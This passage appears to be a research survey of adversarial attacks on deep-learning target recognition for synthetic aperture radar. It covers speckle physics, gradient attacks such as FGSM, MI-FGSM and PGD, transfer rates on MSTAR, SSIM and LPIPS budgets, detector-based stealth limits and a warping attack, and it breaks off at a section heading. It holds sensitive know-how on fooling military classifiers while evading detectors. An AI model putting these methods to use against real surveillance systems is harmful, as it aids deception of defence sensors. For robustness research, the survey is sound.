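# Adversarial perturbations in synthetic aperture radar images: speckle, phase and the limits set on an attack

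## How SAR images, speckle and adversarial perturbations work

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radar echoes received along a flight path into a fine-resolution image. It illuminates the scene with its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. Its uses include mapping, environmental monitoring and military surveillance. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a class, such as a vehicle type, to an object in sensor data. Much recent ATR software for SAR relies on deep neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, a weakness researchers first found in networks for photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within a stated limit, chosen to make a classifier err. It can turn a correct classification into a wrong one while leaving the image looking much the same.

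Attacks on photographs are usually limited by a cap on how much the pixel values may change, which approximates what a person would fail to notice. This convention is awkward for SAR images because each pixel begins as a complex number with an amplitude and a phase, and interference within the pixel gives even a uniform field a strong grain, known as speckle. Judging any rule about "small" changes therefore requires knowing how the image is formed.

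### From echoes to the classifier's input

An aircraft or satellite carries the radar past the scene while it sends out pulses. The receiver compares each echo with a stable internal oscillator and stores each time sample as a complex number with an in-phase and a quadrature part. The modulus of this number is the strength of the echo, and its angle, the phase, depends on path length. An echo from distance r returns with phase −4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength and the factor is 4π rather than 2π because the pulse travels out and back. At 9.6 GHz, a common frequency for vehicle imaging, λ is about 3.1 cm, so moving a reflector 1.6 cm away from the radar turns its phase through a full circle. Because phase is this sensitive to distance, the oscillator has to keep a steady phase for the whole pass, and course slides from ESA (2021) list this coherence among the basic requirements of SAR.

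Raw echoes do not look like an image because each point on the ground spreads its energy over many pulses and many samples. A processing step called focusing gathers that energy again. Range compression correlates each received line with the transmitted pulse. Azimuth compression (azimuth is the direction of flight) correlates successive lines with the phase history that a point at that range would trace as the radar passes. The range resolution is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. Focusing produces a single-look complex image, in which every pixel keeps its amplitude and phase and no averaging has been done.

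Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, describe a version of this process for small images of single vehicles. They begin with samples over frequency and viewing angle, resample them to a rectangular grid, multiply by a window function, pad the array with zeros and apply a two-dimensional inverse Fourier transform. They use a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz around 9.6 GHz and an angular span of 0.051 radians, with 85 × 85 samples padded to 128 × 128. Without the window, the bandwidth would give a range resolution of about 0.25 m and the angular span a cross-range resolution of about 0.31 m. The window makes both slightly coarser but weakens the side lobes.

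A single reflector appears as a peak with side lobes around it, so it never fills exactly one pixel. Neighbouring pixels cannot vary independently, because the 85 × 85 samples fill only 44% of the padded frequency grid and the rest holds zeros. An attack that changes pixels arbitrarily will generally introduce frequencies that the processor has set to zero, so no echoes passing through that processor could have produced the change.

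Most classifiers do not receive the complex image. A Disasters Charter glossary uses the term "detection" for the step that removes the phase and keeps only the amplitude. (Amplitude is the modulus of a complex pixel, and intensity is the square of the amplitude.) *Deep Learning Meets SAR* (Zhu, Montazeri and colleagues, 2020) puts the dynamic range of high-resolution TerraSAR-X satellite images at up to 90 dB, a factor of a billion in intensity, with most pixels dark and a long tail of bright ones. Standard convolutional networks cannot handle such a range, so practitioners clip the amplitudes, normalise them or take their logarithms. Peng and colleagues scale each vehicle image to the interval from 0 to 1, train on random 88 × 88 patches and test on the central patch of the same size. If the scaling divides by the brightest pixel, one new bright reflector darkens the rest of the image,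 which rarely happens in photographs of ordinary scenes.

A perturbation can enter this chain at four places:

- **The scene.** *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) proposes to place additional reflecting objects on the target and computes their positions, shapes, sizes and amplitudes. The radar then images the altered scene in the ordinary way.
- **The echoes.** A jammer can transmit false returns while the radar is collecting, so that the deception passes through focusing with the genuine signal.
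- **The complex image.** After focusing and before detection, an attacker with access to the file can alter amplitude, phase or both.
- **The classifier's input.** Here the attacker edits the cropped and rescaled array directly. Peng and colleagues observe that most earlier work on SAR did this, with algorithms borrowed from photography.

Peng and colleagues call an attack digital when the attacker feeds an altered array straight to the network, and physical when the altered object must still fool the network after the victim's own sensor has imaged it. Changing the input array at the end of the chain gives the attacker the finest control over single pixels but also requires the most access, since the attacker must already be inside the victim's processing system.

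Focusing is linear, so if an attacker adds a signal to the echoes, the complex image changes by the focused version of that signal, and the perturbation can be described in either form. Detection, which keeps only the amplitude of each pixel, is not linear. If the original pixel is z and the addition is w, the new amplitude |z + w| can lie anywhere between the absolute difference and the sum of |z| and |w|, depending on their relative phase. When z and w are equally strong, the result can be anything from zero to double the original amplitude, and an attacker who works only with amplitudes can't predict it.

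### Where speckle comes from

The same interference goes on inside every pixel without any attacker. Take a patch of grass and one resolution cell 0.3 m across. The cell contains many small scatterers (blades, clods, stones), and the kth of them returns an echo with amplitude aₖ and phase φₖ. The complex pixel is their sum:

z = Σₖ aₖ exp(iφₖ)

A half-wavelength is 1.6 cm, so the phase runs through about nineteen full turns across the depth of the cell. Blades scattered through the cell therefore have effectively random phases, and one can treat the φₖ as independent and uniform between 0 and 2π.

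The statistics of z follow in a few steps. The average of exp(iφ) over a full circle is zero, so z has mean zero. The real part of z is Σ aₖ cos φₖ. Since cos² averages to one half, its variance is R/2, where R is the sum of the mean values of aₖ². The imaginary part has the same variance, and the two parts are uncorrelated because cos φ sin φ averages to zero. With many scatterers of comparable strength, the central limit theorem makes both parts Gaussian. The probability density of the pixel is then

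p(z) = exp(−|z|²/R) / (πR)

which depends on the modulus of z and not on its angle. This is what statisticians mean by a circular Gaussian. In polar coordinates the density separates into a factor for the phase and a factor for the amplitude, and a change of variable from amplitude A to intensity I = A² gives the third line below.

| Quantity | Distribution | Density | Standard deviation over mean |
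|---|---|---|---|
| Phase θ | Uniform | 1/(2π) | not applicable |
| Amplitude A, one look | Rayleigh | (2A/R) exp(−A²/R) | 0.52 |
| Intensity I, one look | Exponential | (1/R) exp(−I/R) | 1 |
| Intensity I, average of L looks | Gamma | (L/R)^L · I^(L−1) · exp(−LI/R) / Γ(L) | 1/√L |

Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues (2020) give the same argument in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* and note that the standard deviation of single-look intensity equals its mean, so a uniform field has a local signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, far below that of an optical image. Under the exponential law, 95% of pixels on uniform ground have intensities between 0.025 and 3.7 times the true reflectivity, a spread of nearly 150 to 1.

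The number of looks, L, is how many independent intensity measurements are averaged into each pixel. Averaging four looks halves the relative spread, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 10%. Fracastoro and colleagues note that averaging in space or frequency causes a loss of resolution proportional to L. Vehicle recognition depends on fine detail, so it mostly uses single-look images, which have speckle at full strength. Software that works with amplitudes can take the square root of the averaged intensity. *A speckle filter for Sentinel-1 SAR Ground Range Detected data* (2021) gives the resulting probability density, which reduces to the Rayleigh law when L = 1.

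Since R only sets the scale of these distributions, one can factor it out. That is the multiplicative model:

I = R · n

Here R is the reflectivity of the ground and n is speckle with mean 1 and variance 1/L. The equation can be rewritten as I = R + R(n − 1), where the second term acts like additive noise whose standard deviation is proportional to R, so a bright field fluctuates more in absolute terms than a dark one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log I = log R + log n, and the fluctuation then has the same size everywhere, about 5.6 dB for a single look. Fracastoro and colleagues warn that the logarithm of single-look speckle is far from Gaussian and has a nonzero mean, so methods built for Gaussian noise do not fit it well.

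Speckle is called noise for convenience. Transmitting more power does not reduce it, because all the echoes in the sum grow by the same factor. It is also repeatable, since a second pass from exactly the same position over undisturbed ground would produce the same speckle from the same scatterers. A large enough change in viewing angle shifts the relative path lengths and produces a new pattern with the same statistical distributions. Speckle is also correlated between neighbouring pixels because of the window function used to suppress side lobes.

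### Where the multiplicative model fails

The derivation required many scatterers of comparable strength. Grass has them, but a vehicle usually doesn't, because its flat plates meet at right angles and form corners that send the pulse straight back. Fracastoro and colleagues treat such reflectors as the opposite extreme from speckle: the intensity is extremely large, noise hardly affects it, and the multiplicative model does not hold.

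The exponential model of speckle soon fails as a steady reflector in the cell gets brighter. If a reflector of intensity K·R shares a cell with ordinary speckle of mean intensity R, the ratio of standard deviation to mean for the cell's intensity is √(1 + 2K)/(1 + K). This ratio is 1 for speckle alone (K = 0), 0.42 for K = 10, and 0.14 for K = 100, where the reflector is 20 dB brighter than the speckle. The model also fails for a cell with two equal reflectors and little else. The intensity then varies between zero and twice the mean as their relative phase changes, and values near the two ends are the most likely.

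Finer resolution makes such cases more common because a smaller cell contains fewer scatterers. In an image of a vehicle at 0.3 m resolution, the surrounding ground follows the speckle laws closely, but the vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with dim cells between them. Each bright point is a scattering centre, a localised or extended source of radar return described by a few physical parameters. The shadow behind the vehicle returns almost no echo. Any limit on perturbations based on speckle statistics is therefore well justified for the background but poorly justified for the target, which is the part that should determine the class.

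### Adversarial perturbations as constrained problems

An attacker starts from an input x with true label y and a classifier F. In the usual formulation, which Peng and colleagues adopt, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

The function D measures distance between inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget. Only D is specific to the type of data. Some algorithms search for the smallest δ that causes an error instead of fixing ε. Peng and colleagues cite two, DeepFool and the attack of Carlini and Wagner.

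The standard choice for D is an Lp norm of the perturbation:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

For p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single pixel. For p = 0 it is, by convention, the number of pixels that change, however much each changes. On an 88 × 88 image, a limit of ε on the largest single change lets the attacker alter all 7,744 pixels and reach a Euclidean length of 88ε, whereas a p = 0 limit of 10 lets the attacker alter only ten pixels but doesn't restrict how much each one changes.

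Finding δ is a matter of calculus when the attacker can inspect the network. Let J(x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training made small for correct answers. For a small change, J(x + δ, y) is roughly J(x, y) plus the inner product of δ with the gradient ∇J. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the inner product is largest when every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step:

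x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The linear approximation is crude over a step of that size. The iterative form takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip[ xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) ]

where α is the step size and the clipping pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. A further variant, the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), replaces the current gradient with a running sum of normalised past gradients, so that the search does not turn at every local wrinkle of the loss. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, run such attacks with a budget of 0.06 and ten steps.

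None of these formulas models the radar. The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient, and the same ε applies to a pixel in deep shadow and to one on a bright corner of the turret, although their natural fluctuations are very different under the multiplicative model. For complex inputs, the gradient must also be redefined.

### White-box and transfer attacks

The method above requires the gradient of the victim's own network, which makes it a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can query the victim many times and learn from its outputs, or can build perturbations on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and hope that they also fool the victim. Wan and colleagues argue that only the second approach, called a transfer attack, is realistic against a military radar, because its operator will not publish the network or answer thousands of queries.

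Wan and colleagues measured how much less often an attack succeeds on networks other than the surrogate it was built on. They trained ten networks on images of military vehicles and counted the share of correctly classified test images that an attack turned into errors. With AlexNet as the surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded 100% of the time on AlexNet itself, but only 5.0% to 35.0% of the time on the other nine networks. With VGGNet16 as the surrogate, it again succeeded 100% of the time on the surrogate, and 26.0% to 61.0% of the time on the others. When they built perturbations on nine networks together and tested them on the tenth, MI-FGSM succeeded 39.0% to 68.0% of the time.

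A white-box success rate of 100% shows that perturbations within the budget can cause errors on nearly every input, but it is weak evidence of the danger from an attacker without access to the model. The choice of surrogate affects transfer rates so much that a comparison between two attacks means little unless both use the same surrogate, victim and ε.

### The MSTAR dataset

Most experiments in this field use data from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), which the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) funded. The programme collected the data with a Sandia National Laboratories X-band radar, and AFRL still lists the set on its *Available Data* page. Each item is a complex-valued image of 128 × 128 pixels at 0.3 m resolution, with horizontal polarisation on both transmission and reception, and the views cover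 the full circle around each vehicle. The ten usual classes are two tanks (T62, T72), four armoured carriers (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70), an artillery vehicle (2S1), an air defence gun (ZSU23/4), a truck (ZIL131) and a bulldozer (D7).

Researchers conventionally train networks on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down, and test them on images taken at 15°. The version that Peng and colleagues describe has 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images, but the counts vary with the copy and the selection. Wan and colleagues list 233 training images of the BTR60, where Peng and colleagues list 256. *Co-domain Symmetry for Complex-Valued Deep Learning* (2021) describes the whole collection as 15,716 images in eleven classes, but its experiments leave out one class, which contains clutter without a target.

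The test is lenient because the network is tested on the same vehicles it was trained on, seen from an angle two degrees lower. In the table of Peng and colleagues, each class's training and test images come from a single serial number. Their eight networks score between 96.3% and 98.1%, and *Magnitude Is All You Need?* (2026) puts typical accuracy on the ten classes at about 99%. With so few errors on clean images, accuracy hardly separates one design from another, and studies of robustness use the same narrow setting.

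Every MSTAR image is complex-valued, but many pipelines discard the phase at the start. *SurReal* (2019) lists the input options for a real-valued network: amplitude alone, real and imaginary parts as two channels, those two plus the amplitude, or amplitude and phase. An amplitude classifier receives only pixel amplitudes, while a two-channel classifier receives the real and imaginary parts of each pixel as separate channels. A complex-valued classifier uses complex numbers for its inputs, weights and internal operations.

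There is a decent case for discarding the phase. *Deep Learning and Earth Observation to Support the Sustainable Development Goals* (2021) states that the absolute phase of a single-channel image has no direct meaning, whereas the relative phase between two polarisations or two acquisitions matters a great deal. MSTAR has one polarisation, and the usual task presents one image at a time, so neither kind of relative phase is available. Zhu and colleagues write that the most valuable information in SAR data lies in the phase, but they are referring to image formation and methods that combine several channels or passes, so the two positions are compatible. It is less clear how useful the phase differences between neighbouring pixels of a single image are to a classifier.

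Keeping the phase made little difference to clean accuracy in *EMWaveNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared ordinary networks with complex-valued versions of the same designs on 547 test images set aside from the 17° data. AlexNet scored 99.82% and its complex-valued counterpart 99.64%, while VGG19 scored 99.64% and its counterpart 99.82%. Each gap amounts to one image. These results give a designer who cares only about clean accuracy little reason to keep the phase, so amplitude classifiers dominate the literature on attacks.

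### What should count as a small change

A perturbation can have a large norm even when the physical change it represents is small. For example, multiplying every pixel of a complex image by −1 has the same effect as moving the whole scene 0.8 cm farther from the radar. No amplitude changes, yet the Euclidean distance between the two images is twice the norm of the original, the most that a change of phase alone can produce. Zhu and colleagues call for radar interferometry networks in which adding a constant phase to the input only adds the same constant to the output.

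If a radar images the same field twice, from angles different enough to produce a new speckle pattern, the pixels of the two single-look images differ in intensity by an average amount equal to the reflectivity itself, although the field has not changed. Conversely, raising the value of one pixel very slightly is a tiny change under every norm, but a point reflector cannot brighten one pixel without also brightening its neighbours and side lobes.

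*SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes designing effective attacks that also match the properties of SAR imagery as an open problem. Researchers have taken four approaches. Some limit the change in pixel values, using the same norms as attacks on photographs. Others let the speckle vary and hold the underlying reflectivity fixed, or nearly so. A third group allows any change that a few physical reflectors on or near the vehicle could have produced, even if it is visible in the image. For complex data, *Perturbing the Phase* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change only the magnitude, attacks that change only the phase, and attacks that can change both. A phase-only attack would have no effect on a classifier that uses only amplitude. The approaches differ in what must stay unchanged for a SAR input to count as only slightly perturbed, so each forbids perturbations that another permits.

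## The case for measuring SAR perturbations as in optical images

Most SAR classifiers receive an ordinary array of grey values, produced by detection and scaling. The network applies the same kind of convolutions to this array as it would to a photograph, and an attacker can differentiate its loss in the same way. Only this array can influence the network's output, so the simplest way to limit a SAR perturbation is to limit the change in the array, as researchers do for photographs.

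### Why pixel norms remain attractive

Norms make the attacker's search easy. The attacker can enforce a limit on the largest change by clipping, and a limit on Euclidean length by scaling down the whole perturbation by a single factor. Both operations take almost no time and give the nearest permitted perturbation. Peng and colleagues write that researchers generally choose the ℓp norm with p = 0 for sparse changes, p = 2 for stealth and p = ∞ for efficiency.

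Norms also give laboratories a common unit. A budget of 0.06 on images scaled from 0 to 1 means about 15 grey levels out of 255 in any laboratory. Limits based on radar physics depend on a model of the scene, and two groups with different models may have no shared scale for comparing their attacks.

The best argument for norms is that they cover the worst case within a given distance of an image. Let B be the set of all arrays within ε of the image, and let S be the set of arrays that a radar could actually produce. A classifier that is correct on all of B is also correct on every member of S that lies in B, so the tester doesn't have to work out what S contains. This helps a defender who doesn't know which jammers or reflectors the attacker owns. It also covers an intruder who edits the file directly and so isn't constrained by radar physics.

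The argument holds in only one direction. A successful attack within B may rely on arrays that no radar could produce, so a high success rate can overstate the danger from physical attackers. A failed attack proves little, because an algorithm such as MI-FGSM tries only a handful of the arrays in B. B also excludes some realisable changes that are large in the norm. For example, an attacker could place a metal corner by hand and raise one pixel from 0.1 to 0.6, a change far larger than a budget of 0.06 allows.

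### The first SAR studies

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tested the standard optical attacks on SAR networks. Peng and colleagues report that teams led by Chen and Li applied FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack to networks for scene classification and target recognition, which failed under extremely small perturbations. Chen's team concluded that adversarial examples transfer well between dissimilar SAR models. Li's team suggested that more complex models are more vulnerable. The early studies also found that different attacks on different networks tend to push MSTAR vehicles into the same few wrong classes.

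The Carlini and Wagner attack is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. Du and colleagues then trained a faster alternative, a generative network that maps an original image to its adversarial version.

Chen's conclusion about transfer looks optimistic beside later measurements by Wan and colleagues, in which perturbations built on AlexNet fooled some other networks only 5.0% of the time. The studies used different surrogates and budgets, so the two results need not conflict. The early work established that SAR networks, like optical ones, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but it did not examine whether a small norm means the same thing in both kinds of image. Peng and colleagues object that these studies "directly transfer" optical attacks, and add that perturbations with very small bounds are sensitive to noise and filtering.

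### What SSIM and LPIPS compute

Researchers who work on photographs have also doubted that Lp norms are a good measure of imperceptibility. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) lists the use of these norms among the limitations of early robustness studies. SAR researchers have since used two replacements, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS).

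SSIM comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*. They started from the fact that the brightness of a surface is the product of illumination and reflectance. Since a change of light leaves the structure of objects alone, they wanted a measure that reacts weakly to overall brightness and strongly to lost structure. SSIM compares two aligned patches in their means (luminance), their standard deviations (contrast) and their correlation (structure), and combines the results. The usual form is

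SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the patch means, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat patches. Identical patches score 1, and averaging over patches gives a score for the whole image.

Wang and colleagues illustrated SSIM's advantage over pixel error by distorting one photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210. That is a typical change of 14.5 grey levels, close to what a budget of 0.06 allows. Shifting the brightness gave an SSIM of 0.990 and stretching the contrast 0.917, while salt-and-pepper noise gave 0.775, blurring 0.705 and JPEG compression 0.695. All five distortions have the same Euclidean norm. In a larger test, they validated SSIM against people's ratings of 344 images compressed with JPEG or JPEG2000.

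LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced, measures distance inside a neural network. Both images pass through a network such as AlexNet or VGG, trained to classify photographs. At each position in several layers, the software scales the vector of activations to unit length, takes the difference between the two images, weights each channel and squares the length of the result:

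d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ(x) − fₗₚ(x₀))‖²

Here fₗₚ is the scaled activation vector at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions, wₗ holds the channel weights and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. A lower value means more similar images.

The weights (1,472 for VGG) come from human judgments of photographs, not radar images. Online workers saw a colour patch of 64 × 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the closer one, taking about three seconds per choice. The training patches came from the 5,000 photographs of the MIT-Adobe 5k collection, and the patches for validating the metric on artificial distortions came from another set of photographs, RAISE1k. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, spatial warps and artefacts of image-processing networks.

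Even on photographs the advantage is moderate. Over six test sets, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between people at 73.9%. Features from three classification networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and Euclidean distance scored 63.2%. SSIM, which was meant to improve on Euclidean distance, scored 63.1%.

SSIM and LPIPS can both serve as a budget. *DASH* (2025), an attack on optical classifiers, uses SSIM as its constraint and reports similar results with LPIPS. But LPIPS becomes less trustworthy once somebody optimises against it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search for images that LPIPS rates as close to a source but people find wildly different. With the VGG version and an LPIPS limit of ε, the search moved images an average of 16.2 times ε from the source in Euclidean distance, compared with 3.0 times for a hardened version of the metric. LPIPS can also overstate small changes.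 In *R-LPIPS* (2023), photographs with perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel received quite large LPIPS values despite looking nearly unchanged, probably because adversarial perturbations work by disturbing the convolutional features that LPIPS measures.

### A detector as the judge of stealth

A metric still needs a limit above which its value is too high. *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and colleagues, received by the *Journal of Radars* in September 2025) uses an object detector to set that limit.

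Su and colleagues divided the MSTAR images of each vehicle class about equally between an attacker and the owner of the victim network. The attacker applies compound transformations to the images and builds perturbations on an ensemble of surrogate networks. Averaged over several ensembles and victims, this attack reduced accuracy to 8.96%, about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Su and colleagues then searched for solutions that lower both the victim's accuracy and the LPIPS distance from the original image. Because these aims conflict, the search returns a Pareto set, a range of solutions in which neither aim can improve unless the other gets worse.

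To choose one solution, they ran the detector YOLOv10 over the set and located the point at which it begins to find the perturbation. With other detectors the chosen point moved:

| Detector | Perturbation factor | LPIPS | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0.0310 | 0.407 | 28.81% |
| DETR | 0.0330 | 0.431 | 25.19% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0452 | 0.570 | 12.37% |

The perturbation factor scales the change to the image. If it is a fraction of the pixel range, as such budgets usually are, 0.031 is about 8 grey levels out of 255. As the factor rises, LPIPS rises and the victim's accuracy falls. This trade-off depends on the attack and the victim, but the detector determines how large a factor the attacker can use. Against Faster R-CNN the attacker can use a factor 46% larger than against YOLOv10, and the victim's accuracy drops to less than half.

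The LPIPS value of 0.407 therefore describes one detector on one kind of perturbation, not a natural boundary between hidden and visible perturbations of SAR images. A more sensitive detector would lower it. Su and colleagues also repeated the procedure under six defence strategies. The factor then ranged from 0.0310 to 0.0369 and the accuracy from 28.81% down to 19.90%, so the limit also depends on the defence.

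The method's merit is that it replaces a vague appeal to human eyesight with an observer that another laboratory can run. Its weakness is that it applies the detector only after the search. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a defender has a large advantage over any attack that ignores the defender's own model, because the defender can train on samples from that attack. An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the search, and Carlini and Wagner broke many published detection methods that their designers had declared effective. The thresholds in the table assume an attacker who does not include the detector in the search.

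### Moving pixels instead of adding to them

*SRAW-Attack*, from January 2026, still uses the optical measures of visibility, but it warps the image slightly, as if stretching a rubber sheet, instead of adding a perturbation to it.

The attack lays a 3 × 3 grid over the image and puts a control point at the centre of each cell. Moving these nine points warps the rest of the image using thin-plate splines, which are smooth interpolating functions. Each pixel's new position is an affine function of its old position plus a weighted sum of r² ln r terms, where r is the distance to a control point. Bicubic interpolation then fills in the pixel values. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can backpropagate the classifier's loss to the control points and adjust their 18 offset coordinates. Each iteration averages the gradient over several warped copies, adds momentum and pulls back any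 point that has moved too far.

The central point covers the vehicle and gets a tight limit, while the eight outer points cover mostly background and get a looser one. *SRAW-Attack* justifies the difference by claiming that changes to the background are generally harder to notice and that SAR classifiers rely heavily on background clutter, which it illustrates with attention maps. If the second claim holds, an attacker can do much of the damage without visibly distorting the vehicle. The weakness would also partly reflect the lenient MSTAR test, in which a network can benefit from clutter unrelated to the vehicle.

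The experiments used eight networks and a random split of MSTAR, with three quarters of the images for training. With full access to each network, the warp succeeded 78.62% of the time on average, from 70.59% on ConvNeXt to 85.94% on Swin-T. Eight competing attacks averaged between 69.62% and 74.11%, but they may have been poorly tuned, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. On VGG, the single-step FGSM succeeded 79.11% of the time and the iterative MI-FGSM only 73.36%, although several steps with a new gradient at each normally work at least as well as one step with the same budget.

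The result against adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed examples, is more informative. The examples here were made by projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack limited by a pixel norm. On a ResNet defended in this way, the warp succeeded 62.95% of the time, while the other attacks succeeded between 43.64% and 50.42% of the time. Training against one set of permitted changes gave less protection against changes of another type, which the worst-case argument for norms does not account for.

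*SRAW-Attack* measures the visibility of perturbations with SSIM, LPIPS and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic form of mean squared error in which higher values mean less error.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping (SRAW) | 30.09 | 0.5724 | 0.2930 |
| PGD | 31.48 | 0.5109 | 0.3440 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 29.01 | 0.5633 | 0.3521 |
| MI-FGSM | 30.85 | 0.4369 | 0.4051 |

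The warp has the best SSIM and LPIPS of all nine attacks, but four attacks, led by PGD, have better PSNR. The warp's lead in SSIM over the Carlini and Wagner attack is less than 0.01, and Zhang and colleagues caution that SSIM was not designed to handle large geometric distortions. Its lead in LPIPS is wider, and LPIPS was calibrated on distortions that included warps, although the images were photographs.

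The warp's LPIPS of 0.293 does not show that it would go undetected, even though it is below the 0.407 at which YOLOv10 began to detect the perturbations of Su and colleagues. Those perturbations were of a different kind, and a detector might find bent clutter easier or harder to spot than added noise at the same LPIPS. The letter also doesn't include a test with human observers. It says that realising the warp in an actual radar scene "remains challenging", with deceptive jamming as a possible route.

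### Who has to be deceived

Every budget in this section is a proxy for what some observer must not notice. Gilmer and colleagues criticise research on defences for leaving that observer undefined, and they sort attacks by what the attacker must preserve. Under the strictest rule, the altered input must be indistinguishable from a given original. A looser rule allows noticeable changes as long as the content survives. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. A still looser rule requires only that the input look unsuspicious, with no original for comparison. Under the loosest rule, the attacker may submit any input.

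An analyst who checks SAR images by eye seldom has an unperturbed copy of the same pass, and in a physical attack no such copy exists. Gilmer and colleagues argue similarly that when someone wears a disguise, the undisguised face is a meaningful starting point only if the defender saw it. The analyst can instead judge whether the image looks like a normal radar image of a vehicle. LPIPS, SSIM and the norms all measure distance from the original, and staying close to the original is a stricter requirement than looking normal to this analyst.

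The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the scale used to display the image. Suppose an attack adds 0.031 to a background pixel of amplitude 0.05 and to a bright pixel of amplitude 0.8. On a linear grey scale the two changes are equal. On a decibel scale the background pixel rises by 4.2 dB and the bright one by 0.3 dB, so a perturbation that is faint on a linear display may be obvious in the shadows on a decibel display. A claim that a perturbation is imperceptible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaling.

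Human vision is irrelevant if an automatic check inspects the image. The check could be a detector such as YOLOv10, a comparison with an earlier pass or a test of whether the background still follows speckle statistics. Each is sensitive to different changes, so a perturbation tuned to pass one may fail another badly.

Some systems use software to screen thousands of vehicle images before an analyst sees any of them, and that software could discard a misclassified tank without anyone opening the file. The attacker then only needs the classifier to mislabel an image that still shows a tank. A tight norm reflects the tester's choice of experiment more than any restriction on this attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues would call the result a toy game if somebody presented it as a security finding. They accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations, and measuring how sharply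 a network's output changes around its inputs is a reasonable one.

### Radar plausibility and the value of comparison

The most serious objection to SSIM and LPIPS on SAR data is that visual resemblance has little to do with whether a radar could have produced the image. Two single-look amplitude images of the same uniform field with independent speckle have the same mean and variance but zero covariance, so their SSIM reduces to c₂/(2σ² + c₂). With the customary c₂ of 0.0009 for images scaled from 0 to 1, a field of mean amplitude 0.2 scores about 0.04. This is far below the score of any attack in *SRAW-Attack*, although neither image has been attacked. If the software scales the same field to a mean of 0.05, perhaps because one bright corner dominates the image, the score rises to about 0.4.

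When the warp shifts grainy background by a pixel or so, it destroys much of the background's pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original. This lowers SSIM even if an analyst would see only ordinary clutter. An SSIM of 0.57 would suggest obvious damage in a photograph, but the change might not be noticeable in a SAR image. Conversely, an additive pattern can score well on every optical metric while containing frequencies that the processor sets to zero.

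Defenders of the optical measures can accept all this and still use them to compare attacks. If two attacks have the same success rate against the same victim model, on the same images with the same scaling, the one with the lower LPIPS has disturbed the amplitude image less by a fixed standard. That ranking doesn't depend on radar plausibility, and an imperfect measure shared by all attacks is better than a different one for each.

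That reply is sound for norms and weaker for the perceptual metrics.

PGD ranks ahead of the warp on PSNR but behind it on SSIM and LPIPS, so the ranking depends on the metric. Averaging only over successful adversarial examples, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) does for norm distortion and SSIM, can distort the ranking further. An attack that fails on difficult images has them excluded from its average, while a stronger attack that needs larger changes to succeed on them looks more visible. A fair comparison would use the same images, scaling and metric for every attack, and report visibility at equal success rates.

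## The case for limits drawn from speckle statistics

A speckle-based limit is set by how much images of the same ground naturally vary between passes. A change counts as small if the altered image could plausibly show the same scene with a different speckle pattern. In the multiplicative model I = R · n, the attacker may replace the speckle n with another plausible pattern but must leave the reflectivity R unchanged, or nearly so. Without the condition on R, an attacker could erase a tank and fill the gap with ordinary clutter.

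A limit based on speckle statistics suits an observer who has no unperturbed copy of the image and can only judge whether the ground looks realistic. Software already makes comparable checks. *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images* (Mandelli, Cannas and colleagues, 2024) describes forensic detectors that locate edited regions in SAR amplitude images from inconsistencies in the traces of processing.

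### One additive budget on dark and bright pixels

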